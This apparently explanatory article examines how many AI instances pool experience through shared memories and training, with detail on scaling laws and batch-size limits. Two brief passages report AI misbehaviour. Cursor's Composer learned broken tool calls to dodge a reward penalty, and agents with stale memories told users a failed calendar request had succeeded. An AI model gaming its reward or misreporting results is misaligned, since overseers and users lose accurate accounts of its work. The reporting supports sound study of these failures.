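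The arm's first moves suggest why. The trained copies made much the same correction in every trial, while the model with notes adjusted its correction to the scene. The copies appear to have learned the average correction from training, but not when to depart from it. Tu concedes that the test of training was too small to detect a gain below about 14 points. On a harder task, the notes added only six points, which could be due to chance.

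Lessons from failure worked slightly better when stored in the weights in the phone test, but helped only as notes in the robot test. This may be because the lessons contained different things. Each phone lesson paired a failed action with the action that later worked, and such pairs often recurred, whereas each robot lesson came with a picture of one particular scene. Neither experiment tested the kind of physical skill that the T-shirt-folding robots learn. Conventional software moved the robot arm in Tu's experiment, so the model only had to name a point.

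*Harness the Memory* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven ways of storing the same histories, one of which trained a small set of added weights. On questions about long conversations, a 32-billion-weight model scored 0.40 out of 1 with the added weights and 0.68 with the best of the written stores. The gap was much smaller on simulated household tasks, where the same model completed 22.4% with no memory, 29.9% with the added weights and 32.1% with written strategies drawn from past attempts. Its slower responses took 5% longer with the added weights and 34% longer with the written strategies. But in a model a quarter of the size, the added weights lowered the completion rate from 5.7% to 3.0%.

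Notes have a clear advantage over training when a collective changes its model. Wu and colleagues gave a larger model step sequences recorded by an eight-billion-weight model of the same family. The larger model's success rose by 3.2 points when it used the sequences as notes, but fell by 1.4 points when it was trained on them. When the eight-billion-weight model received records from a different family of models, its success rose by 3.6 points with notes and fell by 7.5 with training. A company that replaces its model can therefore keep its notes, but has to rebuild what it had trained into the old model's weights.

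Lessons stored in a model's weights are also harder to override. Wu and colleagues trained models on one version of some apps and tested them on the next. The outdated training lowered success by 8.4 points. Up-to-date notes raised the success of untrained models by 3.3 points, but models with both the old training and the new notes did worse than those with only the notes. Notes were less likely to correct items that had come up more often in training.

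### What a growing store costs

The first limit is the space in a model's working context, the text it can take into account at once. Even when a retrieved lesson fits, it takes some of the model's attention away from the task. Huang and colleagues found that retrieving 20 entries instead of one helped with questions about past conversations, where the entries contained the answers. But on the household tasks, the best method lost about seven points when it retrieved five entries instead of one, and two simpler search methods did worse than no memory.

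Some methods also slow down as the history grows. Huang and colleagues lengthened the history from 6,000 to 262,000 tokens and tested whether a model could tell which of several conflicting facts was current. A method that grouped experience into bundles of skills improved its score from 0.32 to 0.51, but its time per question rose from about one second to 98 seconds because the model had to read every bundle. Simple search indexes stayed below ten seconds but improved less.

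Lessons can also do more harm than good when they repeat what a model has already learned. *REM* (2026) tested a memory for programming agents with five models and found that it helped the mid-ability models and made the strongest worse, though each model had only one run. In the banking test, by contrast, the stronger model gained more percentage points from corrections than the weaker one. Banking tasks depend on a particular bank's rules, which even a strong model has to look up, while a strong programming model may already have learned most of what another model would write down. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern in their phone tests, where notes helped most on tasks that the writer could solve and the reader could not.

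Retrieval errors become more common as a store fills with similar entries. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested how well two models from 2024 could choose the right written skill from a library. Accuracy fell to half its maximum once the library held about 84 to 92 skills. *SkillRouter* (2026) describes a specialised search system that can handle far more. It searched about 80,000 skills and ranked a correct one first for 74% of 75 test requests. It needed the full text of the skills to do this, and comparable systems that used only names and descriptions lost 37 to 44 percentage points. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey of such libraries, concludes that the main difficulty shifts from writing good skills to finding them.

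Adding new lessons to a memory can keep an agent from retrieving better old ones. *Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (2026) describes an agent that read only the two best matches from its memory. Its success rate rose from 44.4% with no memory to 46.8% with 20 lessons, but fell to 43.2% with 30, because narrow new rules had pushed broader ones out of the top two. Retrieving more entries brought the rate back to 46.8%. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* that separate stores for different kinds of task can also reduce such interference.

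Duplicate entries take up the same few places. In the MemoryCode test, Hu and colleagues compared a pool that the system could revise with one that only grew. On three sets of tasks, the revised pools ended with 40, 17 and 1 shared entries, and the growing pools with 462, 467 and 493. The agents did better with the revised pool on all three sets.

How fast the work of merging grows depends on the method. If every instance contributes lessons at the same rate, the number of entries to check rises in proportion to the number of instances. Comparing each entry with every other would make the work grow with the square of the number of entries, and 100,000 entries form about five billion pairs. ShareMem compares each new lesson with at most five similar entries, so 100,000 lessons would need at most 500,000 comparisons. A hierarchy reduces the work of coordination in a human organisation in the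 same way. It also has a similar drawback to ShareMem, which misses any conflict between entries that its search doesn't bring together.

Stale entries are harder to find than duplicates because they were correct when an instance wrote them. *Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on simple office tools that changed without notice. In one case, a calendar renamed its "attendees" field to "guests". The tool's current definition listed the new name, but agents that had used the old one often repeated it. The calendar accepted the request but saved a meeting with no participants, and the agent told the user that the request had worked.

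Xu and colleagues also tested tools whose documentation left out a detail, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest. Agents without experience succeeded 63% of the time, agents with valid experience 100% and agents with outdated experience 23%. The problem appeared in conversation histories, memory files, retrieved notes and stored skills, and it grew with the number of past tasks. In a shared memory, one outdated entry could mislead every instance that retrieves it. Xu and colleagues found that telling agents about the update barely helped. Checking the result after each action did help, but it more than doubled the number of model calls.

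Companies deal with stale entries in several ways. GitHub deletes Copilot's memories after 28 days, even those that are still correct. Copilot's agents also check a memory against the current code before using it, and in GitHub's own tests (2026) they found and corrected false memories that engineers had planted. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a periodic clean-up in which a model reads the store and the records of past sessions, then writes a new store with duplicates merged and outdated entries replaced. The old store is left unchanged, so people can compare the two and reject the new one. But comparing them takes more work as the store grows, unless people check only a sample.

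## How much each additional instance's experience adds

Cheap merging improves a larger collective only if the thousandth copy's experience still contains something useful. Researchers usually estimate this by training the same kind of model on larger and larger amounts of data and measuring its error. In many fields the error falls roughly as a power law:

error = floor + A × D^(−α)

D is the amount of pooled experience, and A sets the scale. The *floor* is the error that would remain however much experience of the same kind the collective pooled. The rest is reducible error, and the *scaling exponent* α determines how fast it falls as D grows. If every instance contributes the same amount, D is proportional to the number of instances, n, and the reducible error falls as n^(−α). With α = 0.4, ten instances have 10^(−0.4), or about 40%, of the reducible error of one instance.

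| Growth of the collective | Share of the original reducible error removed, α = 0.4 | Same, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 instances | 60% | 21% |
| 10 to 100 | 24% | 16% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9.5% | 13% |
| Still left at 1,000 | 6% | 50% |

With α = 0.4, the first nine extra instances in a pool of 1,000 remove six times as much error as the last 900. Halving the reducible error takes six instances with α = 0.4 and about 1,000 with α = 0.1.

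### Where the exponent comes from

Such curves became well known through language models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a law relating a model's error to its size and the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues revised it in 2022. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the revision showed that most large models of the time had trained on far too little text. The revision's rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per weight, or 1.4 trillion tokens for a model with 70 billion weights.

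The 2022 law adds one term for model size to another for data, treating their effects as independent. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) found that this fails when a small model trains on a lot of text or a large one on little. Their replacement raises the sum of the two terms to a fitted power. When they predicted their largest training runs from smaller ones, the average error fell from 5.2% to 0.7%, though on another set of runs it fell only from 2.5% to 2.3%. In the new law, size and data reinforce each other, so the same pooled experience helps a larger model more. The 2022 law also assumes that a model sees each token only once. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes a correction in which repeated tokens quickly lose their value.

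Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, explain the exponent α by how far back in a text a model can find useful information. Suppose the correlation between two words a distance s apart fades as s^(−β). A model trained on D tokens can detect a correlation only if it exceeds random noise, which shrinks as D^(−1/2), so the model can use words up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty that more context could remove falls as s^(−γ), the reducible error falls as D^(−γ/(2β)), which gives α = γ/(2β). This formula closely matched the curves of small models trained on children's stories and on Wikipedia articles.

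If this account is right, the kind of experience determines how much another instance adds. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that general features of training determine the exponents, and that data affect only A. Better data would then lower the curve without making it steeper.

Exponents for success at a task, which matter more to a collective of workers, vary widely. In *The Curse of Precision*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm on different numbers of demonstrations. When the arm put a peg into a hole with 10 millimetres of clearance, failures fell with an exponent of 0.72, so ten times as many demonstrations would remove 81% of them. When it stacked slender blocks eight millimetres wide, the exponent was 0.06, and the same increase would remove only 13%. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, expanding the training fleet from 16 to 96 robots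 raised success at packing phones from 86.7% to 98.3%. This is an almost eightfold drop in failures with six times as many robots, which is unusually steep, but two fleet sizes are too few to establish a scaling law.

### What thousands of hours of driving added

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025) at the chip company NVIDIA measured how a driving network's error changes with the amount of training data. The network predicted a car's path over the next three seconds from a front camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction such as an upcoming turn. They trained it on ten sets of recordings, ranging from 16 to 8,192 hours, from more than ten countries, and measured how far the predicted end point was from the car's real position.

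| Manoeuvre | Exponent α | Floor, as a share of the error at 16 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 0.396 | 54% |
| Keeping to a lane | 0.413 | 55% |
| Changing lanes | 0.348 | 64% |
| Turning | Needed a different formula | A plateau began to appear at 8,192 hours |

After 8,192 hours of driving, the average error was 91 centimetres. Naumann and colleagues estimated that reducing it by another 1% would take about 4,000 more hours, reducing it by 3% would take about 29,000, and reducing it by 5% would take about 273,000.

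The floor causes most of this increase. On the fitted curve, the error at 8,192 hours is 58.1% of its starting value, and the floor is 54.3%, so further driving could remove at most about a fifteenth of the remaining error. With the same exponent and no floor, cutting the error by 5% would take only about 1,100 more hours.

A forecast for a larger collective therefore depends heavily on the floor, which is hard to measure. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two when language-model error was fitted against model size. A forecast of driving error was also too optimistic. A curve fitted to the datasets of up to 2,048 hours predicted that 4,793 hours would be enough to reach an error level that actually took 8,192. For models that predict the effects of a robot's actions, *RoboJEPA* (2026) made forecasts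 two to three times more accurate by letting the exponent vary with the amount of training computation.

The floor also depends on the network's size. A larger network needed only about 3,000 hours to match what the smaller one achieved with 8,192. When more data seems to stop helping, a small network may therefore be part of the reason.

### Predicting a driver and driving a car

All these driving results are *open-loop*, meaning that the network predicts what a human driver did in a recording, and its mistakes have no consequences. In a *closed-loop* test, it steers a simulated car, so each small mistake changes what the camera shows next. The car can end up in positions no recorded driver was in.

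When Naumann and colleagues ran their networks in a simulator on two quiet highway routes, the distance between failures grew with the training data only up to 256 hours. It then stayed at around one kilometre, although the open-loop error kept falling as the data grew to 8,192 hours.

In *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (December 2024), Zheng, Yang and colleagues trained driving models on up to four million recorded demonstrations. Open-loop error fell as D^(−0.188), where D is the number of demonstrations, but closed-loop performance followed no power law. Scores for navigation and efficiency rose steadily, while safety and comfort improved quickly at first and then slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of test did not use fully matching conditions, which may explain part of the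 difference.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Waymo, which operates driverless taxis. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. In their simulator, failures fell toward a constant level, following a power law in training computation. But training computation depends on model size as well as the amount of data, so the result does not isolate the value of experience.

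The design of the planner may explain some of the disagreement. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of planner trained on the same simulated scenes. One kind outputs a single best estimate of the path, which can be a poor compromise. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs straight into it. This planner's closed-loop gains slowed after about 8,000 scenes. The other kind draws one path from the range of plausible ones, and it kept improving at a steady rate up to the largest training set.

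The source of the experience matters too. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a driving model received extra open-loop training for difficult situations, and its pedestrian collision rate in simulation rose from 36% to 75%. Two rounds of closed-loop training then cut the rate to 12%. This favours pooled learning, because deployed copies can record the consequences of their own actions, which recordings of human drivers don't contain. It also means the driving curves may not accurately predict how much deployed copies would gain. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws for robots mostly describe data gathered before deployment and don't directly cover machines that keep learning in use.

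### What more of the same experience cannot supply

A collective that adds instances on ordinary roads, without selecting for rare situations, may learn little about the situations it handles worst. When Zheng and colleagues increased the examples of moving from a side road onto a main road from 643 to 1,485, while keeping the total amount of training data the same, the error in that situation fell by 17%. On their overall curve, an improvement of that size would take 2.7 times as much data. With a base of two million demonstrations, that means more than three million extra.

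A network can sometimes learn to handle a situation missing from its training data by training on other situations. Zheng and colleagues left out all examples of steering around obstacles at high speed, then tested the network on them. With 50,000 demonstrations it did worse than in similar situations that the training had covered, but with two million it did about as well. It had apparently combined fast driving with slow manoeuvres around obstacles. The value of additional clips also depends on where they were recorded. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), fitted curves showed the largest early gains from clips recorded in Boston and Singapore, while clips from Pittsburgh improved the model more steadily and were worth more in large amounts.

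Sensors can also limit the precision a robot arm learns from demonstrations. The data it needs rise steeply as the required precision approaches a limit, which Xu and colleagues estimated at 2.35 millimetres of clearance for the peg task. Without the camera on the arm's wrist, the limit was 3.85 millimetres, because more demonstrations cannot supply the missing view. The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. A program that inserted the peg in one direct movement succeeded only about half the time at five millimetres, against 98% for a cautious one that kept correcting its position. But training on only the direct program's successes lowered the limit to 1.27 millimetres, because the right movement was easier to infer from the camera images.

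Sometimes the records contain more information than the training method uses. In *DriveVLA-W0*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained a large network to copy drivers' actions. A hundredfold increase in data, to 70 million video frames, reduced its path error only from 1.54 to 1.48 metres. When the network also had to predict the camera images, the same increase reduced the error from 1.60 to 1.06 metres. A second type of network improved about as much with either method, so the first result may not apply to other networks.

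Driving networks also did not learn which vehicle to watch when given more data. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, examined the internal signals of networks trained on different amounts of data. With more data, the networks became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but in near-collisions they still registered the dangerous one too late. When the researchers corrected these internal predictions, the planned paths became safer. Networks that imitated human drivers stopped improving after about 20,000 scenes, and they had far more collisions than networks that practised in simulation and received rewards, which used at most 10,000.

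### Why one lesson can be worth n times as much

Falling returns per copy do not by themselves make a large collective a poor investment. Each curve so far shows how much one user of the data gains, whereas a collective has n users. Economists call a good *non-rival* if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A lesson is non-rival among copies, because all of them can run the same improved policy at once. The value of the nth instance's experience then follows in three steps:

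1. An instance that learns alone has a reducible error of a. When n instances pool equal amounts of experience, each has an error of a × n^(−α).
2. The nth instance's experience lowers this error by roughly the slope of the curve, α × a × n^(−α−1).
3. All n instances benefit, so the total reduction is n × α × a × n^(−α−1) = α × a × n^(−α).

The contribution to the whole collective therefore falls only as n^(−α), much more slowly than the contribution to any one member. Suppose an instance on its own would make 100 avoidable errors a day, and α is 0.4:

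| Instances (n) | Avoidable errors per instance each day | Prevented in each instance by the nth one's experience | Prevented in the whole collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.8 | 0.063 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 0.0025 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 0.0001 | 1.0 |

As the collective grows from 100 to 10,000 instances, the benefit of adding one more falls by a factor of about 630 for each member, but only 6.3 for the collective as a whole. A smaller exponent can make an additional instance more useful. With α = 0.1, the thousandth instance would prevent five errors a day across the collective, twice as many as with α = 0.4, because slower learning has left more errors to remove.

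If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, they would record the 273,000 hours in NVIDIA's estimate in three days, and every car could use the result.

The derivation assumes that every instance can use the lesson. In the test with simulated bank customers, lessons from one task gave no measurable help with others. If a collective grows by taking on unrelated work, n in the formula should count only the instances that do the same kind of work. The derivation also treats each instance's records as equally informative, although overlapping records add less.

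Sharing also doesn't remove the limit on what each instance can gain. In the example, pooling can prevent at most 100 avoidable errors per instance a day, and with 1,000 instances it already prevents 94.

### Small errors in long tasks

Preventing an error is worth more when the error would spoil more work. Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of them must succeed, and each fails independently of the others. An instance that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 0.99^100, or 37%, of its tasks. At 99.9% per step, it completes about 90%, so reducing the error rate per step by less than one percentage point makes it about two and a half times as productive. Another tenfold reduction in errors, to 99.99% per step, raises completion only from 90% to 99%, though the gain would be larger on longer tasks.

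If the chance of error per step is e, an instance completes half of its tasks when they are about 0.69/e steps long. If e has no floor, it falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of instances, so this task length grows as n^α. Going from one instance to 1,000 would make the length about 16 times as great if α = 0.4, and twice as great if α = 0.1.

Such reliability can require an enormous amount of experience. Going from 99% to 99.9% reliability means removing nine tenths of the errors, which takes 10^(1/α) times as much experience. That is about 316 times as much when α = 0.4 and ten billion times as much when α = 0.1. If the curves for the robot arm continued that far, it would need about 24 times as many demonstrations with 10 millimetres of clearance around the peg, and about 180,000 times as many with 4 millimetres.

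Agents may do better on real tasks than in this calculation. They may notice and repair mistakes, and if errors cluster in a few hard tasks, more of the others succeed. But a floor on the error rate still limits the length of tasks they can complete reliably. If half a percent of steps fail for reasons that more experience cannot correct, an instance that cannot repair its mistakes will fail more than half of all tasks longer than about 140 steps, however many copies share their lessons.

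## How far parallel experience can speed up learning

A collective gathers experience quickly because all its instances work at the same time, but it can't learn from that experience as quickly. Each update to the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so part of the learning has to happen in sequence. For example, Cursor could update its code-suggestion model Tab at most 16 times a day, because each cycle took at least an hour and a half. A hundred times as many users would make each update more accurate, but the limit would still be 16 a day.

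The steps have to happen in sequence because a gradient describes the error only near the weights where the network computed it. Suppose a network has two weights, at distances x and y from their best values, and its error is 50x² + 0.5y². The gradient is 100x for the first weight and y for the second. A step size of 0.01 corrects the first weight in one step but moves the second only 1% of the way to its best value, and a step size above 0.02 would make the first weight overshoot further each time. At 0.01, reducing y to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 460 steps. More instances can't reduce that number, because the gradient is already exact. Better training methods adjust the step size for each weight, which shortens the sequence but does not remove it.

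### The gradient noise scale

Real gradients are estimates, and more examples make them more accurate. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much this helps. Engineers call the number of examples behind one update the *batch size*, B. For a single weight, the argument runs as follows:

1. The true gradient is g. Gradients from single examples scatter around g with variance σ², so the average over B independent examples has a variance of σ²/B.
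2. The training program moves the weight against this average, multiplied by a step size ε. On average, the error changes by −εg² + ½ε²h(g² + σ²/B), where h is the curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes as the weight moves. The first term is the gain from moving downhill. The second is the loss from overshooting, which noise makes larger.
3. The best step size is ε = (1/h) / (1 + σ²/(g²B)), so a noisier average calls for a smaller step.
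4. With this step size, the expected improvement is:

progress per update = maximum / (1 + B_noise/B), where B_noise = σ²/g²

The maximum, g²/(2h), is the improvement from an update that uses the exact gradient. B_noise is the *gradient noise scale*. If the true gradient is 0.1 and the gradients from single examples vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, the noise scale is 100. An update then achieves 9% of the maximum improvement with 10 examples, 50% with 100, and 91% with 1,000.

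In a network with many weights, G is the list of all their gradients, Σ describes how the gradients of single examples vary around G, and H holds the curvatures. The noise scale becomes tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG), where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A version that leaves out the curvatures takes little compute to measure. It is the total variance of the gradient divided by the gradient's squared length.

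If every update makes only part of the possible progress, training needs more updates. Averaged over a whole run, this gives two formulas:

steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

examples = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

S_min is the number of steps training would take with exact gradients, and E_min is the smallest number of examples needed to reach the same performance. Their ratio, E_min/S_min, is the *critical batch size*, B_crit, which in theory should be close to the average noise scale. In the table, B_crit and S_min are both set to 1,000, and each instance contributes one example to every update.

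| Instances | Steps in sequence | Examples used |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11,000 | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2 million |
| 10,000 | 1,100 | 11 million |
| 100,000 | 1,010 | 101 million |

Growing from 100 instances to the critical size of 1,000 makes learning 5.5 times as fast. Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the number of steps by a factor of only 1.8 and uses 5.5 times as much experience. Adding more instances never makes learning twice as fast as it is with 1,000. These figures assume independent examples, and near-identical records reduce the noise less than the derivation predicts.

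### Measured critical sizes

The useful amount of parallel experience varies enormously between tasks. In 2018, McCandlish and colleagues found critical batch sizes from about 20, for a small network that compressed and reconstructed pictures of house numbers, to over 10 million observations, for the video game Dota 2 played in teams of five. The Dota figure is a lower bound. It is the batch size OpenAI's team actually used, because finding the real limit would have taken too many training runs.

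Complex tasks have larger critical sizes partly because their examples differ more from one another. The critical size also typically rose tenfold or more during training. As a network improves, its gradient shrinks while the noise stays about the same, and halving the gradient quadruples the noise scale. Large collectives can therefore make good use of more instances on hard tasks and late in training.

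In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the limit directly in OLMo, a family of open language models. They took saved versions of models with one and seven billion weights and trained several branches from each version, each with a different batch size. After two billion tokens, they looked for the largest batch that had done about as well as the smaller ones. This critical size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off around 4,096 documents, or about 17 million tokens. The pattern was similar in both models.

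The noise scale was several orders of magnitude lower than these measurements, and in the larger model it also followed a different trend. The easily computed version of the noise scale assumes equal curvature in every direction and a simpler training method than language models use. The mismatch with measurements counts against predicting the critical size from gradient noise, but the formula for steps and examples can still hold if engineers fit B_crit to real training runs. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Power Lines* for language models of several sizes and found that the formula fitted well except at very small batches.

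Their results also show how much data a large batch can waste. With the same amount of text, a model with 610 million weights reached an error of 2.563 when each update used 252 sequences, 2.592 with 1,008, and 2.891 with 8,064. The error was also slightly higher with only 63 sequences, at 2.579, although the 2018 formula implies that the smallest batch always uses data most efficiently. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) proposes a three-term law in which the best batch size can be larger than the smallest.

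The limit also depends on the measure of success. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) reports a critical size of about 570 when the researchers judged a model by its general prediction error, and about a third of that when they judged it by how well it ranked its top suggestions.

As a rough illustration, if each instance contributed one 10,000-token conversation to every update, about 1,700 instances would fill a batch of 17 million tokens. But OLMo learned from every word of its text, while an instance at work may learn only whether it succeeded. That signal is noisier, so more instances could usefully contribute to each update.

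### How serial time grows with experience

The critical size also grows with the total amount of training data. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) reports that it rose steadily as models grew, but larger models usually train on more text, so either could have been the cause. Bergsma and colleagues varied model size and data separately and found that the critical size rises roughly with the square root of the data, regardless of model size. Their exponent for data was 0.46 and the 2024 study's was 0.47, although the two teams used different training methods and definitions.

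Since S_min equals E_min/B_crit, the minimum number of steps also grows with the square root of the data. A hundred times as much experience allows batches ten times as large, but also requires ten times as many sequential steps. A single learner with a fixed batch size would need a hundred times as many steps, but a growing collective still takes longer and longer to learn from the experience it gathers.

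Suppose a collective needs one hour to train on a day's experience at its critical batch size. With 100 times as many instances, and enough chips to process the larger batches in the same time, training would take 10 hours. With 576 times as many, it would take 24 hours, and a collective any larger would gather experience faster than it could train on it at the critical batch size. Batches above the critical size could at most halve the training time.

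This forecast extrapolates from a law fitted to small language models trained from scratch, and the OLMo measurements give reason to doubt it. If the critical size stops growing at some point in training, as it seemed to in OLMo, the number of steps will eventually rise in direct proportion to the data. The collective in the example would then reach its 24 hours once it had grown only 24-fold. Merrill and colleagues show that the square-root law for whole runs would hold if the critical size kept rising as the square root of the data seen so far, but they leave open whether their own curves fit that pattern.

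### Reinforcement learning of language models

Reinforcement learning rewards a model's attempts at a task, so it is closer to learning on the job than training on text is. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-weight language model on competition mathematics. Each update used eight attempts at each problem in a set. The table shows what it took to answer about 77% of test questions correctly, with all runs on the same hardware.

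| Problems per update | Updates | Attempts used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 128 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 1,024 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 2,048 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 4,096 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

The model learned about equally well from each attempt with batches of 64 to 1,024 problems, so larger batches meant fewer updates. With 2,048 problems per batch, it needed 1.6 times as many attempts. With another training method that used one attempt per problem, learning per attempt stayed about the same from 256 to 2,048 attempts per update and fell at 4,096.

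The rise in hours applies to a fixed set of machines. A collective that adds hardware along with instances could still save time above the limit, since the run with 4,096 problems needed only six updates, but it would need 60% more experience. The update counts are inexact because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals.

Even below the limit, the speed-up depends on tuning. Li and colleagues increased the step size with the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 128 to 256 problems but kept the old step size, the model needed 100 updates instead of 60.

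### What larger batches cannot correct

The critical batch size limits how fast a collective learns, but not how much it can eventually learn from its experience. Suppose the instances have collected a million records and the critical size is 1,000. A thousand updates with 1,000 records each will improve the policy much more than one update with all the records. The extra records are therefore still useful, but learning from them takes longer, and how much they finally improve the policy depends on the power law of total experience. The delay matters most when the task changes quickly, or when the next useful experience depends on the last update. For example, a robot that always drops a shirt at the first fold cannot gather experience of the second fold until an update corrects the first.

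Written lessons in a shared memory avoid much of this delay, but instances can't write lessons about the later stages of a task until one of them has got past the earlier stages.

More experience also fails to correct an error that all the records share. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, studied this with *critics*, networks that predict how well an attempt will turn out. A critic can credit or blame individual actions, which makes the gradient less noisy, but its mistakes also push the gradient in a wrong direction. Wei and colleagues measure how well the estimated direction agrees with the true one on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation:

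expected agreement ≈ c / √(1 + ν/B)

Here ν is the noise scale of the estimate and c is the agreement an infinitely large batch would give. If c is 0.8 and ν is 1,000, the agreement is 0.57 with 1,000 attempts, 0.76 with 10,000 and 0.80 with 100,000. A larger collective can bring the agreement closer to 0.8 but cannot raise it above that.

In over 1,200 training runs, critics generally helped with small batches and lost their advantage with large ones. When language models did computer tasks in a terminal, methods with a critic led by up to 5.9 percentage points at 128 and 512 attempts per update. At 2,048 attempts, the difference was at most 0.6 points. The terminal results come from one training run per setting.

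Critics can also replace some of the parallel experience. With a critic, 128 attempts per update achieved about as much as 512 without one, in roughly a quarter of the computing time. A small collective that learns more from each attempt can therefore offset part of a larger one's advantage.

Longer tasks can make use of larger collectives. When Wei and colleagues lengthened a simulated running task from 5 actions to 200, the noise scale of the method without a critic rose from 144 to 4,032. When the only reward comes at the end, it is hard to tell which of 200 actions earned it, so training needs more attempts.

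The same limit applies when the reward is flawed. Cursor's Composer model learned to make broken tool calls because they let it avoid a penalty. With more users, the company would have estimated the training update more precisely, but the update would still have favored broken calls.

### Ways around the limit

A collective can increase its batch size as the critical size grows. Merrill and colleagues trained a one-billion-weight OLMo model with 1,024 documents per update and doubled the number twice, after 168 billion and 503 billion tokens. This took 43% fewer steps than training with 1,024 throughout, and the final training error was slightly lower, at 2.543 compared with 2.549. Using 4,096 documents from the start took 75% fewer steps, but the error was slightly higher, at 2.551. The growing batch did slightly better than the small one on one of three further tests and slightly worse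 on the other two. The fixed large batch may well be the better choice for a collective that needs to learn quickly.

Increasing the batch size during training also works at a larger scale. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, describe a run over about two trillion tokens in which the batch grew from one million to 25 million tokens. To keep learning smooth, the step size had to grow slightly faster than the usual square root of the batch size. Growing batches let a collective use more parallel experience late in training, but the early steps still have to happen in sequence, and extra instances do little to speed them up.

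Instances could also keep working while the weights change, so that training never waits for the slowest attempt. The drawback of this *asynchronous* learning is that attempts come from older versions of the policy. If an update takes 100 seconds and a task takes an hour, the weights an attempt started with are 36 updates old by the time it ends.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, measured how such delays limit training in language models with one and three billion weights. They varied the number of updates between deliveries of new weights to the copies making the attempts. The largest stable step size was roughly inversely proportional to this number, so with twice as many updates, each step could be only about half as large. The additional updates therefore average out more noise but do not move the policy much further from the version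 that produced the attempts.

When the step size was too large, the model's success rate collapsed suddenly, sometimes after a long period of improvement. In runs that collapsed, halving the step size roughly doubled the time before the collapse, so a smaller step could seem to have prevented a collapse that it had only delayed. Song and colleagues tested a basic method that did not correct for old attempts. *Stale but Stable* (2026) proposes limiting updates more tightly when the data are older. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) found that accepting older attempts slowed early learning, while filtering them improved results on six mathematics benchmarks and kept the time saved by not waiting. Asynchronous learning therefore uses machines more efficiently, but each update still builds on the one before.

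A third possibility is for instances to explore different updates in parallel and combine what they find. *Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (2018) studies how much this can help in a search for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function that may have sharp creases. The searchers can test a very large number of points in each round, chosen however they like. For the hardest such functions, they make progress no faster than a method that tests one point per round, and halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Diakonikolas and Guzmán (2018) proved similar limits for many other kinds of bowl-shaped function in *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization*.

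These limits are temporary. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) showed that ordinary gradient descent remains the best method only until the number of rounds reaches about the square root of the number of weights, or about a million rounds for a network with a trillion weights. After that, methods that use parallel tests can be faster.

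A neural network's error is not bowl-shaped, but *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization* (2026) extends the result to functions that can also curve downwards to a limited degree. For any fixed number of tests per round, the number of rounds needed again grows as fast as it does for a sequential method. All these proofs concern the hardest functions of their kind, so real training may be easier to speed up.

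In practice, parallel branches do help. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that ordinary training got worse quickly as the total batch grew, while DiLoCo, whose copies train alone between merges, remained much more stable. A batch four times as large needs a quarter as many steps, so DiLoCo reached a comparable error much sooner. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) describes several attempts to keep the benefits of small batches while training with large ones on repeated text. Only separate training with regular merging gave promising results.

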